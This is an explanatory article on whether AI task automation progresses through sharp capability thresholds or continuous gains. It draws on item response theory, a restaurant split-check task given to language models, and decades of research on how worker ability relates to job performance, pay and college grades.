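# Do capability thresholds or continuous gains better describe AI task automation?

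## What do "threshold" and "continuous" mean for tasks and jobs?

AI task automation is the transfer of tasks from people to artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Researchers disagree about how this transfer progresses as AI improves. On the threshold view, a system fails at a task until its ability passes some level, and after that it nearly always succeeds. On the continuous view, each gain in ability improves results a little across a wide range of tasks. Psychologists who help employers choose staff have long debated the same two views of human workers.

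In one five-minute restaurant task, the computer that prints the bills is down, and a server must write three checks by hand for a table of five. Food is taxed at 8% and alcohol at 10%, appetizers are half price before six o'clock, one dish is free, one guest has a $15 gift card, and two of the checks share a $12 calamari appetizer. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) gave this task and thousands of others to large language models (AI systems that produce text) and asked people with experience in each occupation to grade the answers. One model halved the price of the calamari to $6 but charged the full $6 on both checks, so each was $3.24 too high after tax. Another charged $3 on each and got every total right.

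Mertens and colleagues describe two ways in which models that write the wrong check today might come to write the right one. In "crashing waves", AI systems go quickly from nearly always failing to nearly always succeeding at one narrow band of tasks, and then at the next band. Servers would see a system that gets split checks wrong in spring and practically all of them right by autumn, while it still can't do a four-hour task such as preparing a project status presentation. In "rising tides", the shares of correct checks and usable presentations both rise gradually with each release. Mertens and colleagues plot AI success against the time a task takes a person. In crashing waves the line drops steeply, so a small improvement lets the system do a whole group of slightly longer tasks. In rising tides the line slopes gently, and an improvement raises the success rate for tasks of every length.

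### Tasks, jobs, ability and difficulty

A task is a piece of work that someone can judge as done or not done, such as writing those three checks. A job is the set of tasks one worker does. The same server also takes orders, carries plates and calms customers who have waited forty minutes. Job performance is how well a worker does the whole set over time, and employers measure it by output, supervisors' ratings or records such as accident history.

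Deciding whether a task has been done requires a pass mark. The graders in the restaurant example scored each answer from 1 to 9, where 7 meant usable without edits, 8 meant as good as an average worker's, and 9 meant better than that. Requiring a 9 instead of a 7 in effect makes the task harder, even though the instructions are the same.

Ability is how much a person or system has of a trait that helps it succeed at many tasks. The National Research Council's *The Content Model* (2010) describes a human ability as a fairly lasting attribute that underlies performance in a category of tasks, such as verbal or mathematical ones. Writers on AI usually call this "capability", though AI companies' safety policies use "capability threshold" differently, to mean a level of dangerous capability that calls for extra safeguards. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities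 Ain't All You Need*, distinguish capabilities from tendencies such as risk aversion. More capability never lowers the chance of success, whereas a system can be too cautious or too reckless for a task.

A task's difficulty is the level of ability at which success is as likely as failure. Difficulty and ability are on the same scale, so one can be subtracted from the other.

### The response curve

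The response curve gives the probability of success on a task at each level of ability:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(ability − difficulty)))

Here p is the probability of success, and the inner bracket is the gap between the ability of whoever attempts the task and the task's difficulty. The slope a is a positive number that sets how strongly this gap affects p. The expression exp(x) means e, about 2.718, raised to the power x.

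If ability is one unit above difficulty, a slope of a = 1 gives a success chance of 1/(1 + exp(−1)) = 1/1.368, or about 73%. With a = 10, exp(−10) is 0.000045, so the chance is over 99.9%. When ability equals difficulty, exp(0) is 1 and p is one half for any slope, which matches the definition of difficulty.

This formula is the core of item response theory, a branch of statistics for analysing tests, in which each question (or "item") has its own response curve. McCormack's introduction, *Item Response Theory*, dates the underlying function to 1844 and its use in testing to the late 1950s. In between, biologists used it to model plant and animal growth. Researchers have since applied it to AI, and *Position* (2025), a paper on the theory behind AI testing, calls it the bedrock of current evaluations.

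Analysts can't observe ability directly, so they usually estimate all the abilities and difficulties together from a table of who solved what. As *Position* points out, this analysis may rank one AI model above another even when both get 80 out of 100 questions right, because the questions they missed had different slopes. Multiple-choice tests need one more term in the formula, because guessing alone gets about a quarter of four-option questions right.

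The odds of success are the probability of success divided by the probability of failure, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. For this curve, the log-odds equal a(ability − difficulty), where a is the slope. Each extra unit of ability therefore adds a to the log-odds, whatever the system's starting ability. This multiplies the odds by about 2.7 when a = 1 and by about 22,000 when a = 10.

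Even on the continuous view, an improvement in AI does not raise the success rate on every task by the same number of percentage points. With a = 1, one more unit of ability raises a system's success rate from 50% to 73%, but from 95% only to 98%. The gains are largest on tasks where success is about as likely as failure, and they shrink as the success rate approaches 0% or 100%.

| Ability minus difficulty | Success when a = 1 | Success when a = 3 | Success when a = 10 |
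|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 27% | 5% | under 0.01% |
| −0.5 | 38% | 18% | 0.7% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| +0.5 | 62% | 82% | 99.3% |
| +1 | 73% | 95% | over 99.9% |

The threshold view and the continuous view are therefore two ends of one family of curves. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues note that as a grows without limit, the curve becomes a step, with certain failure when ability is below the difficulty and certain success when it is above. McCormack calls this "perfect discrimination". A question with such a curve separates people just above the difficulty from people just below it, but does not distinguish among those above. When a is small, the curve is close to a shallow straight line, and at a = 0 ability makes no difference.

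Most real cases should lie somewhere in between, and they can be compared by how much ability must increase to raise the success rate from 5% to 95%. That increase is 5.9 units divided by a. On the scale McCormack uses, people in practice range from about −3 to +3, so the increase covers nearly that whole range when a = 1 and about a tenth of it when a = 10. A threshold in the ordinary sense can therefore be a range of ability rather than a single point, as long as the range is narrow compared with the differences among workers or among successive AI systems.

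That comparison matters because the scale for a hidden trait such as ability is arbitrary, as *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026) notes, and the size of the slope depends on the scale. A slope of 10 is therefore steep only relative to a particular unit of ability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts 179 AI models and 38 benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) on one scale. Dividing every ability and difficulty by ten and multiplying every slope by ten would leave all the predicted scores unchanged, so the paper fixes the scale by setting the slope of one benchmark, WinoGrande, to 1.

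Task length is a unit that is easier to interpret. Mertens and colleagues model the log-odds of success as a constant plus a slope times the base-10 logarithm of the time a person needs for the task. The slope is the change in log-odds when a task gets ten times longer, and it is negative when longer tasks are harder. Suppose a system completes half of all one-hour tasks. It would complete 27% of ten-hour tasks if the slope were −1, and fewer than 1% if it were −5.

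Slope describes how sharply success on a task changes as AI improves, while difficulty concerns the order in which AI learns tasks and whether that order follows what people find hard. The two are independent, so settling a dispute about one does not settle a dispute about the other. AI systems could cross a series of sharp thresholds in an order that makes no sense to a human teacher, or they could improve smoothly in the order of a school curriculum.

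### Three curves that look alike

People who say that automation has a threshold may be thinking of any of three curves, each plotted against AI ability. The task curve, described so far, shows success on a single task. The job curve shows performance in a whole job. The decision curve shows whether an employer hands the work to a machine.

A job's curve can differ in shape from the curves of its tasks, because a job mixes tasks of different difficulty, and many sharp steps at different points can add up to a smooth climb. The same is true of benchmarks. When Ho and colleagues fit the response curve to scores on a whole benchmark, the slope reflects how widely its questions vary in difficulty, so the curve can be gentle for the benchmark even if it is steep for every question. For people, *Ability-Performance Relationships in Education and Employment Settings* describes two competing hypotheses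 about the job curve. Under the more-is-better hypothesis, performance keeps rising with ability, while under the good-enough hypothesis, it stops rising above some level.

The decision curve also depends on factors unrelated to whether a system can do the task. In the restaurant example, the model received every price, discount and tax rate in its instructions. In a working restaurant, someone has to connect the model to the orders and the price list, and someone has to pay for that work. Mertens and colleagues stress that they measured capability, not adoption, and that cost and regulation can keep a capable system out of use.

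Performance on a task can improve continuously while the decision to use AI for it depends on a threshold. Suppose each new model raises the share of correct checks by a few percentage points. An owner who accepts at most one wrong check in a hundred will reject every model until one gets at least 99% of checks right.

Now suppose that a tiny gain in ability takes models from always failing at split checks to always getting them right. The server's performance with the model's help improves only slightly, because the server still has to take orders, carry plates and deal with unhappy guests. Restaurants also differ in how hard it is to connect the model to their tills. Some would switch at once, and others would wait for more capable systems that need less help, so the share of restaurants that automate the task could rise gradually. In this case the task curve is sharp, while the job and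 adoption curves are smooth. A job curve can also be steeper than the curve of any task in the job, if a single failed task spoils all the rest.

### Where the evidence on workers and jobs comes from

Much of what is known about the job curve comes from industrial-organizational psychology, the study of people at work. Its researchers give applicants tests, interviews or samples of the work, and later compare the results with how the people hired performed. They usually summarize the comparison with the validity coefficient, the correlation between a test score and later job performance. Employers took an interest because poor choices were expensive. Münsterberg (1913), in *Psychology and Industrial Efficiency*, reported that accident payments came to 13% of the gross earnings of some street railway companies. He devised a laboratory test of attention for streetcar drivers and compared their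 scores with their service records. His chapter *Experiments in the Interest of Telephone Service* describes how telephone companies paid trainee operators through months of schooling, and more than a third left within half a year. One city's telephone system asked him whether experiments could pick out suitable trainees beforehand. Employers' own staff did similar work. *Employment psychology*, an early book in the field, describes a company that tracked the output of every woman hired as an inspector in one shop to compare it with her test results.

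Münsterberg's scoring rule for the drivers already combined a continuous scale with a threshold. Each man had to spot dangers on a moving picture of a street. His score was the number of seconds he took plus ten for every danger he missed. A score below 350 was very good and a score above 550 was very poor, with grades in between. But anyone who missed more than 20 dangers failed, however fast he was. A man who finished in 150 seconds with 30 misses would have scored 450, the same as the experienced drivers, and Münsterberg would still have rejected him.

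The standard American source for descriptions of work is O*NET, the Occupational Information Network, a free database sponsored by the US Department of Labor that replaced the *Dictionary of Occupational Titles*. It has 1,016 occupational titles and detailed data on 923 of them. An occupation is broader than a job. "Commercial aircraft pilot," for example, covers many jobs with different employers and aircraft. Release 31.0 contains 18,838 task statements, or about twenty for each occupation with data. Mertens and colleagues built the restaurant scenario from a statement of this kind, about preparing checks that itemize meal costs and taxes. Raters also score occupations on 52 abilities, both for how important each ability is and for what level of it the work requires. The National Research Council found the rating scales open to criticism. They are also of limited use for identifying thresholds,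 because a rating that an occupation requires a certain level of mathematical reasoning doesn't show whether a worker slightly below that level would fail outright or just do somewhat worse.

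## Does job performance keep rising with ability?

An employer with fifty applicants for ten jobs can rank the applicants by test score and hire the top ten. That makes sense if performance keeps rising with ability, as the more-is-better hypothesis holds. If the good-enough hypothesis is true, everyone above a certain score does the job equally well on average, so the employer could pick ten people from that group at random. Malcolm Gladwell argued for something close to this in *Outliers* (2008). According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Can Aptitude Tests Really Predict Your Performance?*, other critics of testing have suggested choosing at random among people who score in the top half or top third.

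Ability matters under both hypotheses, which differ only in what they predict for people above the cutoff. An ordinary correlation is nearly useless for telling them apart. IQ scores have an average of 100 and a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 15 points. Suppose performance rises in a straight line up to an IQ of 120 and is flat above it. Only about 9% of people score above 120, so a straight line would still account for 97% of the variation that this pattern produces. A plateau starting at 100 would be much easier to notice, because the figure would drop to 73%.

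### How researchers look for a plateau

One method compares the correlation, r, with a statistic called eta. Researchers sort workers into bands by test score and average the performance within each band. Eta measures how closely performance follows these averages, whatever shape they form, while r measures how closely it follows a straight line. If eta is clearly larger than r, the relationship is curved. But each average rests on only some of the workers, so it is hard to tell a real curve from chance variation.

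The power polynomial method looks for one simple bend and is better at finding it. Researchers predict performance from the test score and from the square of the score:

performance = b₀ + b₁(score) + b₂(score²)

A negative b₂ means gains shrink as scores rise, and a positive b₂ means they grow. But the equation describes a parabola, which bends everywhere and has no flat stretch, so a negative b₂ is evidence that gains slow down but can't locate a cutoff.

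Researchers can examine the top of the range directly in two other ways. They can draw a curve through a scatterplot with a lowess smoother, which fits a separate line around each score and gives most weight to the workers with the nearest scores. This way they don't have to assume the curve's shape in advance. They can also divide the scores into segments and calculate the slope in each. Under the good-enough hypothesis, the slope in the top segment should be near zero. Both methods need many high scorers, and most single-workplace studies have few.

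### Workers and students

Coward and Sackett (1990), in *Linearity of ability–performance relationships*, applied the polynomial method to 174 studies of workers who had taken a battery of tests with nine aptitude scales. They found significant curves about as often as chance would produce them. However, Ganzach, Gotlibobski and colleagues (2013) point out in *General Mental Ability and pay* that the average study had only 210 workers. A slight curve present in all the studies might therefore not have reached significance in any one of them. Coward and Sackett also noticed that b₂ was negative more often than positive, which hints that performance gains shrink as ability rises.

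Two decades later, Sackett returned to the question with Arneson and Beatty in *Ability-Performance Relationships in Education and Employment Settings*, using four much larger data sets with 170,286 people in total. They checked that the tests were hard enough to distinguish among the best scorers, drew lowess curves, and fitted polynomials both to everyone and to high scorers alone. They also compared slopes in four segments, divided at the average and at one standard deviation on either side of it. Performance rose with ability in all four data sets, and the slope was commonly steeper at the top than at the bottom.

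Only one of the four studies, Project A, concerns jobs. In the 1980s, it compared US soldiers' scores on the military's aptitude battery with later evaluations of their work. According to NeoAcademic's *Gladwell Was Wrong*, the other three compare test scores with college grades. One covers high school seniors whom researchers began to follow in 1960, and another covers people who took tests in eighth grade in 1988. The largest covers more than 150,000 students who entered 110 colleges in 2006. Project A covers just over 5,000 people, about 3% of the total across the four studies. The evidence against a plateau is therefore very strong for first-year college grades but rather weaker for job performance. It also can't show whether a job requires a minimum level of ability, because the Army and the colleges had already turned away many of the lowest scorers.

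Researchers can find curved relationships in workplace data, not just straight lines, at least for some personality traits. *Too Much of a Good Thing* (2010), a paper on personality and job performance, reviews earlier searches for such curves. One team found them between impulse expression and several aspects of performance. For conscientiousness, the tendency to be careful and hard-working, one study found no curve in five samples, but another found the expected curve in both of its samples.

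### Pay and other life outcomes

Studies of life outcomes have larger samples. In *Can You Ever Be Too Smart for Your Own Good?*, Brown, Wai and Chabris (2021) compared ability in youth with later occupational, educational, health and social outcomes in four cohorts totalling 48,558 people in the United States and United Kingdom. Ability accounted for between 0.2% and 25.6% of the variation in these outcomes, and allowing for a curved relationship explained only a further 0.1 percentage points on average. They found no score above which more ability stopped helping.

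The small gain in explained variation from adding a squared term is weaker evidence against a plateau than it looks. If ability accounts for 10% of the variation in an outcome and the benefit stops at an IQ of 120, the squared term would explain only about 0.16 percentage points more. If the benefit stopped at 100, it would explain more than two points more, so the small gain does count heavily against a plateau there. For higher cutoffs, the slopes among top scorers are more informative.

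When an outcome depends on opportunity, its relationship with ability can curve for reasons unrelated to skill. Gladstone and Barrett (2023), in *Understanding the functional form of the relationship between childhood cognitive ability*, followed 5,858 people born in Britain in one week of 1970 and compared their test scores at age 10 with their finances, mostly measured at 46. Most financial outcomes rose or fell steadily with ability, but debt from credit was highest among people with middling scores. Gladstone and Barrett suggest that people with low scores may have less access to credit, and people with high scores may earn enough not to need it. Neither explanation implies that people of average ability handle money worse than people below average.

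The clearest sign of shrinking gains comes from pay. Ganzach and colleagues analyzed 4,591 Americans who worked more than 35 hours a week in 1993 and had taken a military aptitude test in 1980. They predicted the logarithm of hourly pay from ability, occupational complexity, the squares of both, and their interaction. In occupations of average complexity, their equation implies that moving from one standard deviation below average ability to the average adds about 19% to pay. Moving from the average to one standard deviation above it adds 12%, and moving from one to two standard deviations above adds 5%. In occupations one standard deviation more complex than average, that last step adds 11%.

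Pay in that equation rises over nearly the whole range of scores, so returns diminish but don't plateau. Ganzach and colleagues attribute the bend to a cutoff above which ability adds nothing to performance, but a squared term can't establish a cutoff. The bend also appears only when the equation includes both complexity and its interaction with ability. More able people tend to enter more complex occupations, where ability raises pay more, and this roughly cancels the shrinking gains within occupations of a given complexity.

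Job performance may curve slightly with ability, but apparently less than pay does. If it curved as much, the older studies would probably have detected it. Within occupations, the average correlation between squared ability and pay was −.07 after allowing for the straight-line effect. A curve of that size would be statistically significant about 17% of the time in a sample of 210 workers. Coward and Sackett's 174 studies would then have produced about 30 significant curves for each aptitude scale, compared with about nine expected by chance. Noise in supervisors' ratings could reduce the 30 to about 20.

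In *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners*, Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol (2023) matched 59,000 Swedish men's cognitive test scores from conscription to their wages. Average ability rose with wages up to about €60,000 a year, then levelled off at roughly one standard deviation above the mean. The top 1% of earners scored slightly lower than the men who earned just less than them.

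The Swedish finding describes how able high earners are, not how much able people earn. Suppose every extra IQ point adds €1,000 to a man's salary, and one man in a hundred also gets €200,000 a year by luck. Nearly all the top earners would then be lucky men of about average ability. A plateau like the Swedish one can therefore appear even when pay never stops rising with ability.

The plateau also doesn't appear in the neighbouring countries. Terviö (2023), in *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation*, repeated the analysis with Finnish conscripts and found almost the same curve as in Sweden for the lower 90% of earners, but a steeper one above that. On average, the top 1% of earners stood at the 80th percentile of ability, 12 points above men at the 90th percentile of earnings. Terviö also looked at earnings by ability and found that men's earnings rank rose almost in a straight line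 between the 15th and 90th percentiles of ability, and slightly faster above that. Bratsberg, Rogeberg and Terviö found very similar patterns in Finland and Norway, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *IQ matters more at the very top* (2024).

Terviö couldn't explain why Sweden differs. The two countries may separate earnings from capital income differently, which would mostly affect people with high incomes. Or the Swedes who later earned most may have put less effort into the test. Either way, the Swedish plateau is poor evidence that ability stops helping people at work.

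### How large is the effect?

Job performance can keep rising across the whole range of ability and still rise very little. For decades, the standard figure for how steeply it rises came from Schmidt and Hunter's *The validity and utility of selection methods in personnel psychology* (1998), which put the validity coefficient of general mental ability tests at .51. At that value, a worker one standard deviation above average in ability performs about half a standard deviation above average on the job.

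The .51 correlation goes back to Hunter's analysis of 515 studies of the General Aptitude Test Battery, which the US Employment Service used to refer jobseekers to employers. *GATB Validities*, a chapter of a 1989 National Academies review, gives the average observed correlation as .25 for the cognitive part of the battery. Hunter got the higher figure by applying two corrections to the observed correlations.

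The larger correction was for range restriction. Workers who already hold a job usually differ less in ability than the people who might apply for it, and this narrower spread lowers the correlation. The standard correction is:

corrected r = Ur / √(1 + r²(U² − 1))

Here r is the observed correlation, and U is the standard deviation of ability among applicants divided by the standard deviation among the workers studied. *Rumors of general mental ability's demise are the next red herring* (Cucina and Hayes, 2023) reports that Hunter took the workers' standard deviation to be .67 of the applicants', so U is about 1.49. For jobs that involve analyzing, compiling or computing, the observed correlation of .27 becomes .39 after this correction.

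The other correction was for unreliable ratings. Two supervisors often disagree about the same worker, which also lowers the correlation. Researchers correct for this by dividing the correlation by the square root of the ratings' reliability, which Hunter assumed was .60 (1 would mean perfect agreement). This raises the correlation from .39 to .50, very close to the published .51. About half of the published figure therefore comes from the corrections.

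The National Academies committee objected that Hunter estimated the spread of applicants' scores as if the entire US workforce applied for every job, though people with advanced degrees rarely apply for minimum-wage work. Cognitive scores had a standard deviation of 53.0 across all jobs, but between 45.6 and 49.7 within each of five broad job families. The committee had no data on actual applicants, so it made no correction for range restriction. It also assumed that ratings were more reliable than Hunter had. It estimated the battery's validity at about .30 across 755 studies, with 90% of jobs between .20 and .40.

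The committee also found that the battery predicted performance less well than it used to. In the 264 newest studies, the average observed correlation for the cognitive part was .21. The committee checked whether the mix of jobs or the performance measures had changed, and whether pooling workers from several employers had lowered the correlation, but none of these explained the drop. Range restriction didn't either, because scores in the newer studies were slightly more spread out.

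In 2022, Sackett and colleagues reached a similar value from earlier meta-analyses, which pool the results of other studies. In *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, they revised the estimated correlation between ability and job performance from .51 to .31, arguing that the usual corrections for range restriction were often inappropriate. For *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability* (2023), they pooled studies from this century, covering 153 samples and 40,740 people. The average observed correlation was .16, and the corrected value was .22. True values also varied between settings. If they follow a bell curve, about four in five lie between .08 and .36.

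Critics dispute how the new estimates handle range restriction. In predictive studies, researchers test applicants and follow up those who are hired; in concurrent studies, they test current employees. *Response to speculations about concurrent validities in selection* (2023) objects that Sackett and colleagues assumed range restriction had little effect on concurrent studies without checking real data. Cucina and Hayes add that an earlier meta-analysis of clerical jobs found observed validities of .23 in predictive studies and .21 in concurrent ones, which suggests similar restriction in both. The critics have a point, but restriction could be equally slight or equally severe in both, so the comparison doesn't justify returning to the earlier estimate of .51.

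The critics' better evidence is about how performance is measured. Most of the low figures come from supervisors' ratings, which may reflect how well a worker gets on with people as much as how well they do the work. In Project A, ability had a validity of only .15 for a factor based on ratings by supervisors and peers, but .63 for core technical proficiency and .65 for general soldiering. Before correction for range restriction, the two proficiency figures were .43 and .47, so the correction explains only part of the gap. The proficiency measures included written tests of job knowledge, which resemble ability tests and might inflate the correlation. However, Cucina and Hayes also reanalyzed other data and found validities of .49 for hands-on tests, in which people carry out job tasks in front of an examiner, and .27 for supervisors' ratings.

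Much of the disagreement depends on what counts as performance. A correlation between ability and performance of .2 to .3 seems right when supervisors rate a whole job, and one near .5 is plausible when people do set tasks under test conditions. Both corrections assume that performance rises with ability in a straight line and only make that line steeper, so they don't change the evidence on plateaus.

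### From validity to output

Schmidt and Hunter note that the economic value of a hiring test is directly proportional to its validity. It also depends on how much output varies between workers. *Individual differences in output variability as a function of job complexity* (Hunter, Schmidt and Judiesch, 1990) estimated the standard deviation of output at 19% of the average in low-complexity jobs, 32% in medium-complexity jobs and 48% in high-complexity jobs, excluding sales. Multiplying each percentage by the test's validity gives the expected increase in output for each additional standard deviation of ability, or 15 IQ points.

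| Validity | Chance that the abler of two random workers performs better | Extra output, low complexity | Extra output, medium complexity | Extra output, high complexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| .22 | 57% | 4% | 7% | 11% |
| .31 | 60% | 6% | 10% | 15% |
| .51 | 67% | 10% | 16% | 24% |

If warehouse packers average 100 boxes an hour, those who score one standard deviation above average would pack about 104 if the validity is .22 and about 110 if it is .51. The table uses one validity for all jobs, so it probably understates the difference between simple and complex work. In Hunter's corrected figures, validity ranged from .23 in the simplest jobs to more than .55 in the most complex.

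These numbers also let us compare jobs with the response curve. If success means above-average performance, then with a validity of .22, workers two standard deviations below average in ability succeed 33% of the time, and those two standard deviations above average succeed 67% of the time. With a validity of .51, the figures are 12% and 88%. The slopes are about 0.4 and 1.0 per standard deviation of ability, both far too gentle for a threshold. Even at the steeper slope, raising the chance of success from 5% to 95% would take almost six standard deviations, or close to 90 IQ points. Success on a single task within the job could still change much more sharply with ability.

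### The problem of units

Inferring output from validity assumes that equal gains in ratings mean equal gains in output, which need not be true. Suppose three machinists score 100, 115 and 130 on an IQ test, and their supervisor rates them 5, 6 and 7, so ratings rise in a straight line with ability. If they finish 40, 44 and 60 parts a day, the second 15 points add four times as many parts as the first 15. In another shop with the same scores and ratings, the machinists might finish 40, 56 and 60 parts a day, and then the first 15 points would add four times as many as the second.

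The supervisor has ranked the machinists and attached numbers to the ranking. Ability tests work in much the same way. Test makers usually set the scale so that scores follow a bell curve, and a person with an IQ of 130 did better than about 98% of others. The score doesn't mean that the person has 30% more of anything than someone with an IQ of 100. College grades have the same problem, since nobody knows whether going from a B to an A takes as much extra learning as going from a C to a B.

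A real plateau would appear whatever units performance is measured in. If machinists with ability scores of 115 and 130 do equally well, they finish the same number of parts and deserve the same rating. The evidence against a plateau therefore doesn't depend on the scale, as long as the scale can separate good workers from better ones. A rating form on which every good worker gets the highest mark would create a false plateau, so finding no plateau despite such forms is, if anything, more convincing.

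Whether the line is straight or steeper at the top depends on the scale. Going from the 50th to the 60th percentile of ability takes a quarter of a standard deviation, while going from the 89th to the 99th takes more than one, so a line that is straight in percentiles bends when plotted in standard deviations. Scale also affected the Finnish earnings curve, which was nearly straight over most of its length when Terviö plotted men's rank in earnings, but steepened more visibly at the top when he plotted their earnings in euros.

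Using counts, such as the number of inventors, avoids the problem in measuring output. Terviö cites a study by Aghion and colleagues (2023) that matched Finnish conscripts' test scores to patent filings. About 7% of the men with the highest score on the visuospatial test became inventors, compared with less than 1% of those below the median. Part of that gap may reflect who becomes an engineer, rather than how inventive engineers of different ability are.

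## Is there a minimum ability below which people fail?

A job or a degree mixes easy tasks with hard ones, so average performance can rise steadily with ability even if people below some level almost always fail the hardest tasks. Researchers have to look at single courses and tasks to find such a minimum.

A floor exists if people below a certain level of ability don't succeed, whatever their other strengths. People above that level can still fail. For example, many students with excellent test scores get poor grades because they don't do the work. An ordinary correlation can't isolate a floor, because these students weaken it as much as low scorers who do well, and only the low scorers are evidence against a floor.

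### Looking for an empty corner

Zhou, Kuncel and Sackett (2024), in *Examining the Existence of Cognitive Thresholds in Highly Quantitative College Courses*, looked for minimum ability levels using necessary condition analysis, a method that Jan Dul introduced in 2016. The analyst plots ability on the horizontal axis and results on the vertical axis. If ability is necessary for good results, the upper-left corner is empty, because nobody combines low ability with excellent results. The analyst draws a "ceiling line" along the edge of this corner to show the best result that people at each ability score seem able to reach. Dividing the area of the empty corner by the area of the smallest rectangle that encloses all the data gives a value between 0 and 1, called d. Dul suggested calling values below 0.1 small, 0.1 to 0.3 medium, 0.3 to 0.5 large, and anything higher very large.

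Suppose the students in a sample have mathematics scores from 400 to 800 on the SAT, a US college admission test, and grade averages from 2.0 to 4.0. The ceiling line rises from a grade average of 3.0 at a score of 400 to 4.0 at a score of 600. The empty corner above it is a triangle with an area of ½ × 200 × 1.0 = 100, and the whole rectangle has an area of 400 × 2.0 = 800, so d is 100/800 = 0.125. The line reaches 3.5 at a score of 500, so 500 is the apparent minimum score for a 3.5 average.

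A low d doesn't rule out a strict floor, because d measures the size of the empty corner, not the sharpness of its edge. Suppose scores run from 400 to 800, grades run from 0 to 4, and nobody with a score below 600 averages above 3.5. The empty area is then 200 × 0.5 = 100 out of 1,600, so d is only about 0.06. Under Dul's labels, this counts as a small effect even though the floor has no exceptions.

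Researchers can also mistake a correlation for a floor. When ability and results are correlated, few people with low ability get high results, so the corner looks rather empty even if there is no floor. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. They add that the software gives no margin of error for d, which makes it hard to tell how much of an empty corner is due to chance in a small sample.

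### Physics, mathematics and organic chemistry

The best-known claim that such a minimum exists comes from *Data Mining the University* (Hsu and Schombert, 2010), which compared University of Oregon students' SAT scores with their grades in the advanced courses of their major. No physics or mathematics major with an SAT mathematics score below about 600 had an average above 3.5 in those courses, roughly the minimum for admission to a PhD program. About three quarters of test takers score below 600. In other majors, such as sociology and history, some students with below-average SAT scores reached 3.5, and a few reached 4.0.

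Hsu and Schombert called this evidence "modest". It came from only 60 mathematics majors and 77 physics majors, and if scores follow a bell curve, about 29 of them scored below 600. Combined SAT scores correlated with grades at .46 in mathematics and .40 in physics. If the mathematics score had similar correlations and there were no floor, about three of the 29 would have had grade averages above 3.5. None did, so the finding depends on a difference of about three students. The figure of 600 also came from the same scatterplot.

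Zhou and colleagues repeated the test on students from many colleges and found exceptions. Two of 628 mathematics majors (0.3%) and nine of 526 physics majors (1.7%) had scored below 600 and still averaged above 3.5. The value of d was 0.09 in both subjects. Because the exceptions were so rare, the researchers concluded that they had replicated the Oregon finding. They called mathematical ability a "virtually necessary condition", Dul's term for a condition without which people almost always fail.

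But those percentages count every student in the major, and most of them scored well above 600. Judging by the means and standard deviations, about 55 of the mathematics majors and 45 of the physics majors scored below 600, so the success rate among low scorers was roughly 4% in mathematics and 20% in physics. The physics rate is too high to call "almost never", particularly when only about a third of all physics majors did that well.

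The correlations between SAT scores and grades in these samples were .38 for mathematics and .30 for physics. If scores and grades followed bell curves and there were no threshold, we would expect about 14 exceptions, six in mathematics and eight in physics, compared with the 11 that occurred. These figures are rough, partly because grades can't go above 4.0, but an ordinary correlation still explains most of the apparent threshold.

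The evidence from organic chemistry is clearer because the sample is far larger. Zhou and colleagues collected first-attempt grades in the introductory course from 47,238 students at 130 colleges. The value of d was only 0.03, and the grades in each band of SAT mathematics scores show why.

| SAT mathematics score | Students | Grade above B | Grade of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 400 | 277 | 5% | 3% |
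| 400–500 | 2,906 | 11% | 6% |
| 500–600 | 12,843 | 18% | 10% |
| 600–700 | 21,050 | 31% | 17% |
| 700–800 | 11,114 | 45% | 28% |

Students in the top SAT band were nine times as likely as those in the bottom band to earn a grade above B, but the chance doesn't drop suddenly at any score. The odds roughly double from each band to the next, as they would on a gently sloping response curve. At that rate, going from a 5% to a 95% chance of a grade above B would take more than 800 points, and the whole SAT scale covers only 600. But colleges differ in how strictly they grade, so pooling 130 of them could hide a sharper cutoff at each one.

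Claims about creativity have similar problems. Wai and Brown (2021) report in *Developmental Histories Facilitating the Emergence of Creative Scientific Expertise* that some researchers have used necessary condition analysis to argue that people with below-average reasoning in childhood rarely achieve much creatively later on. Other studies have looked for a level above which more ability stops adding to creativity. Wai and Brown found little consistent evidence of such a level, and the studies that report one disagree on where it is.

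### How a gentle slope can produce a cliff

A second paper from Oregon, Hsu and Schombert's *Nonlinear Psychometric Thresholds for Physics and Mathematics* (2010), explains how the apparent threshold could arise even if no single course requires a minimum ability. They examined 826 term grades from a year-long introductory physics sequence. The chance of an A in a single term rose almost linearly with the SAT mathematics score. But an average of 3.5 typically requires at least eight A's in 16 advanced courses, and the chance of that rises much more steeply with the score.

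If a student has an independent 50% chance of an A in each of 16 courses, the chance of eight or more A's is 60%. With a 30% chance in each course, it drops to 7%. At 20% it is 0.7%, and at 10% it is less than one in 10,000. Most of this sharp drop comes from the requirement to succeed many times.

The calculation exaggerates how steep the drop is, because it treats everyone with the same score as having the same chance of an A. Suppose nine in ten students with a given score have a 15% chance in each course, while the other tenth study much harder and have a 65% chance. The average chance is still 20%, but about 9% of these students would get eight A's, rather than 0.7%. Grades in the introductory physics sequence correlated .75 with grades in advanced courses, so some students do consistently better than others. Part of that consistency comes from ability, but the rest would make the drop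 less steep.

### Effort, preparation and dropping out

Hard work can make up for lower ability, so a strict minimum is less likely, but data are more likely to appear to show one. Hsu and Schombert suggest a simple model in which grades depend on the sum of ability and effort, and the two are unrelated. Suppose success requires ability and effort to total two standard deviations above average. A student of average ability then needs to be two standard deviations above average in effort, as about one person in 44 is. A student one standard deviation below average in ability needs to be three above average in effort, as only about one person in 740 is. In a sample with a few dozen such students, probably none would succeed. The low-ability, high-grade corner of the scatterplot would be empty, even though success is possible at any level of ability.

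Other traits could be necessary too. Zhou and colleagues cite Tynan, Credé and Harms (2020), who found that class attendance, high school grades and scores on the ACT (another college admission test) acted as necessary conditions for high grades. Someone with a high test score who skips every lecture may therefore be unable to get high grades.

A low test score can also reflect poor teaching. Hsu and Schombert take no position on whether the 600 threshold reflects general ability or readiness for college mathematics. If it reflects readiness, a year of extra teaching might raise many students above it. They propose such a year for students who score below 600 but want to study mathematical subjects.

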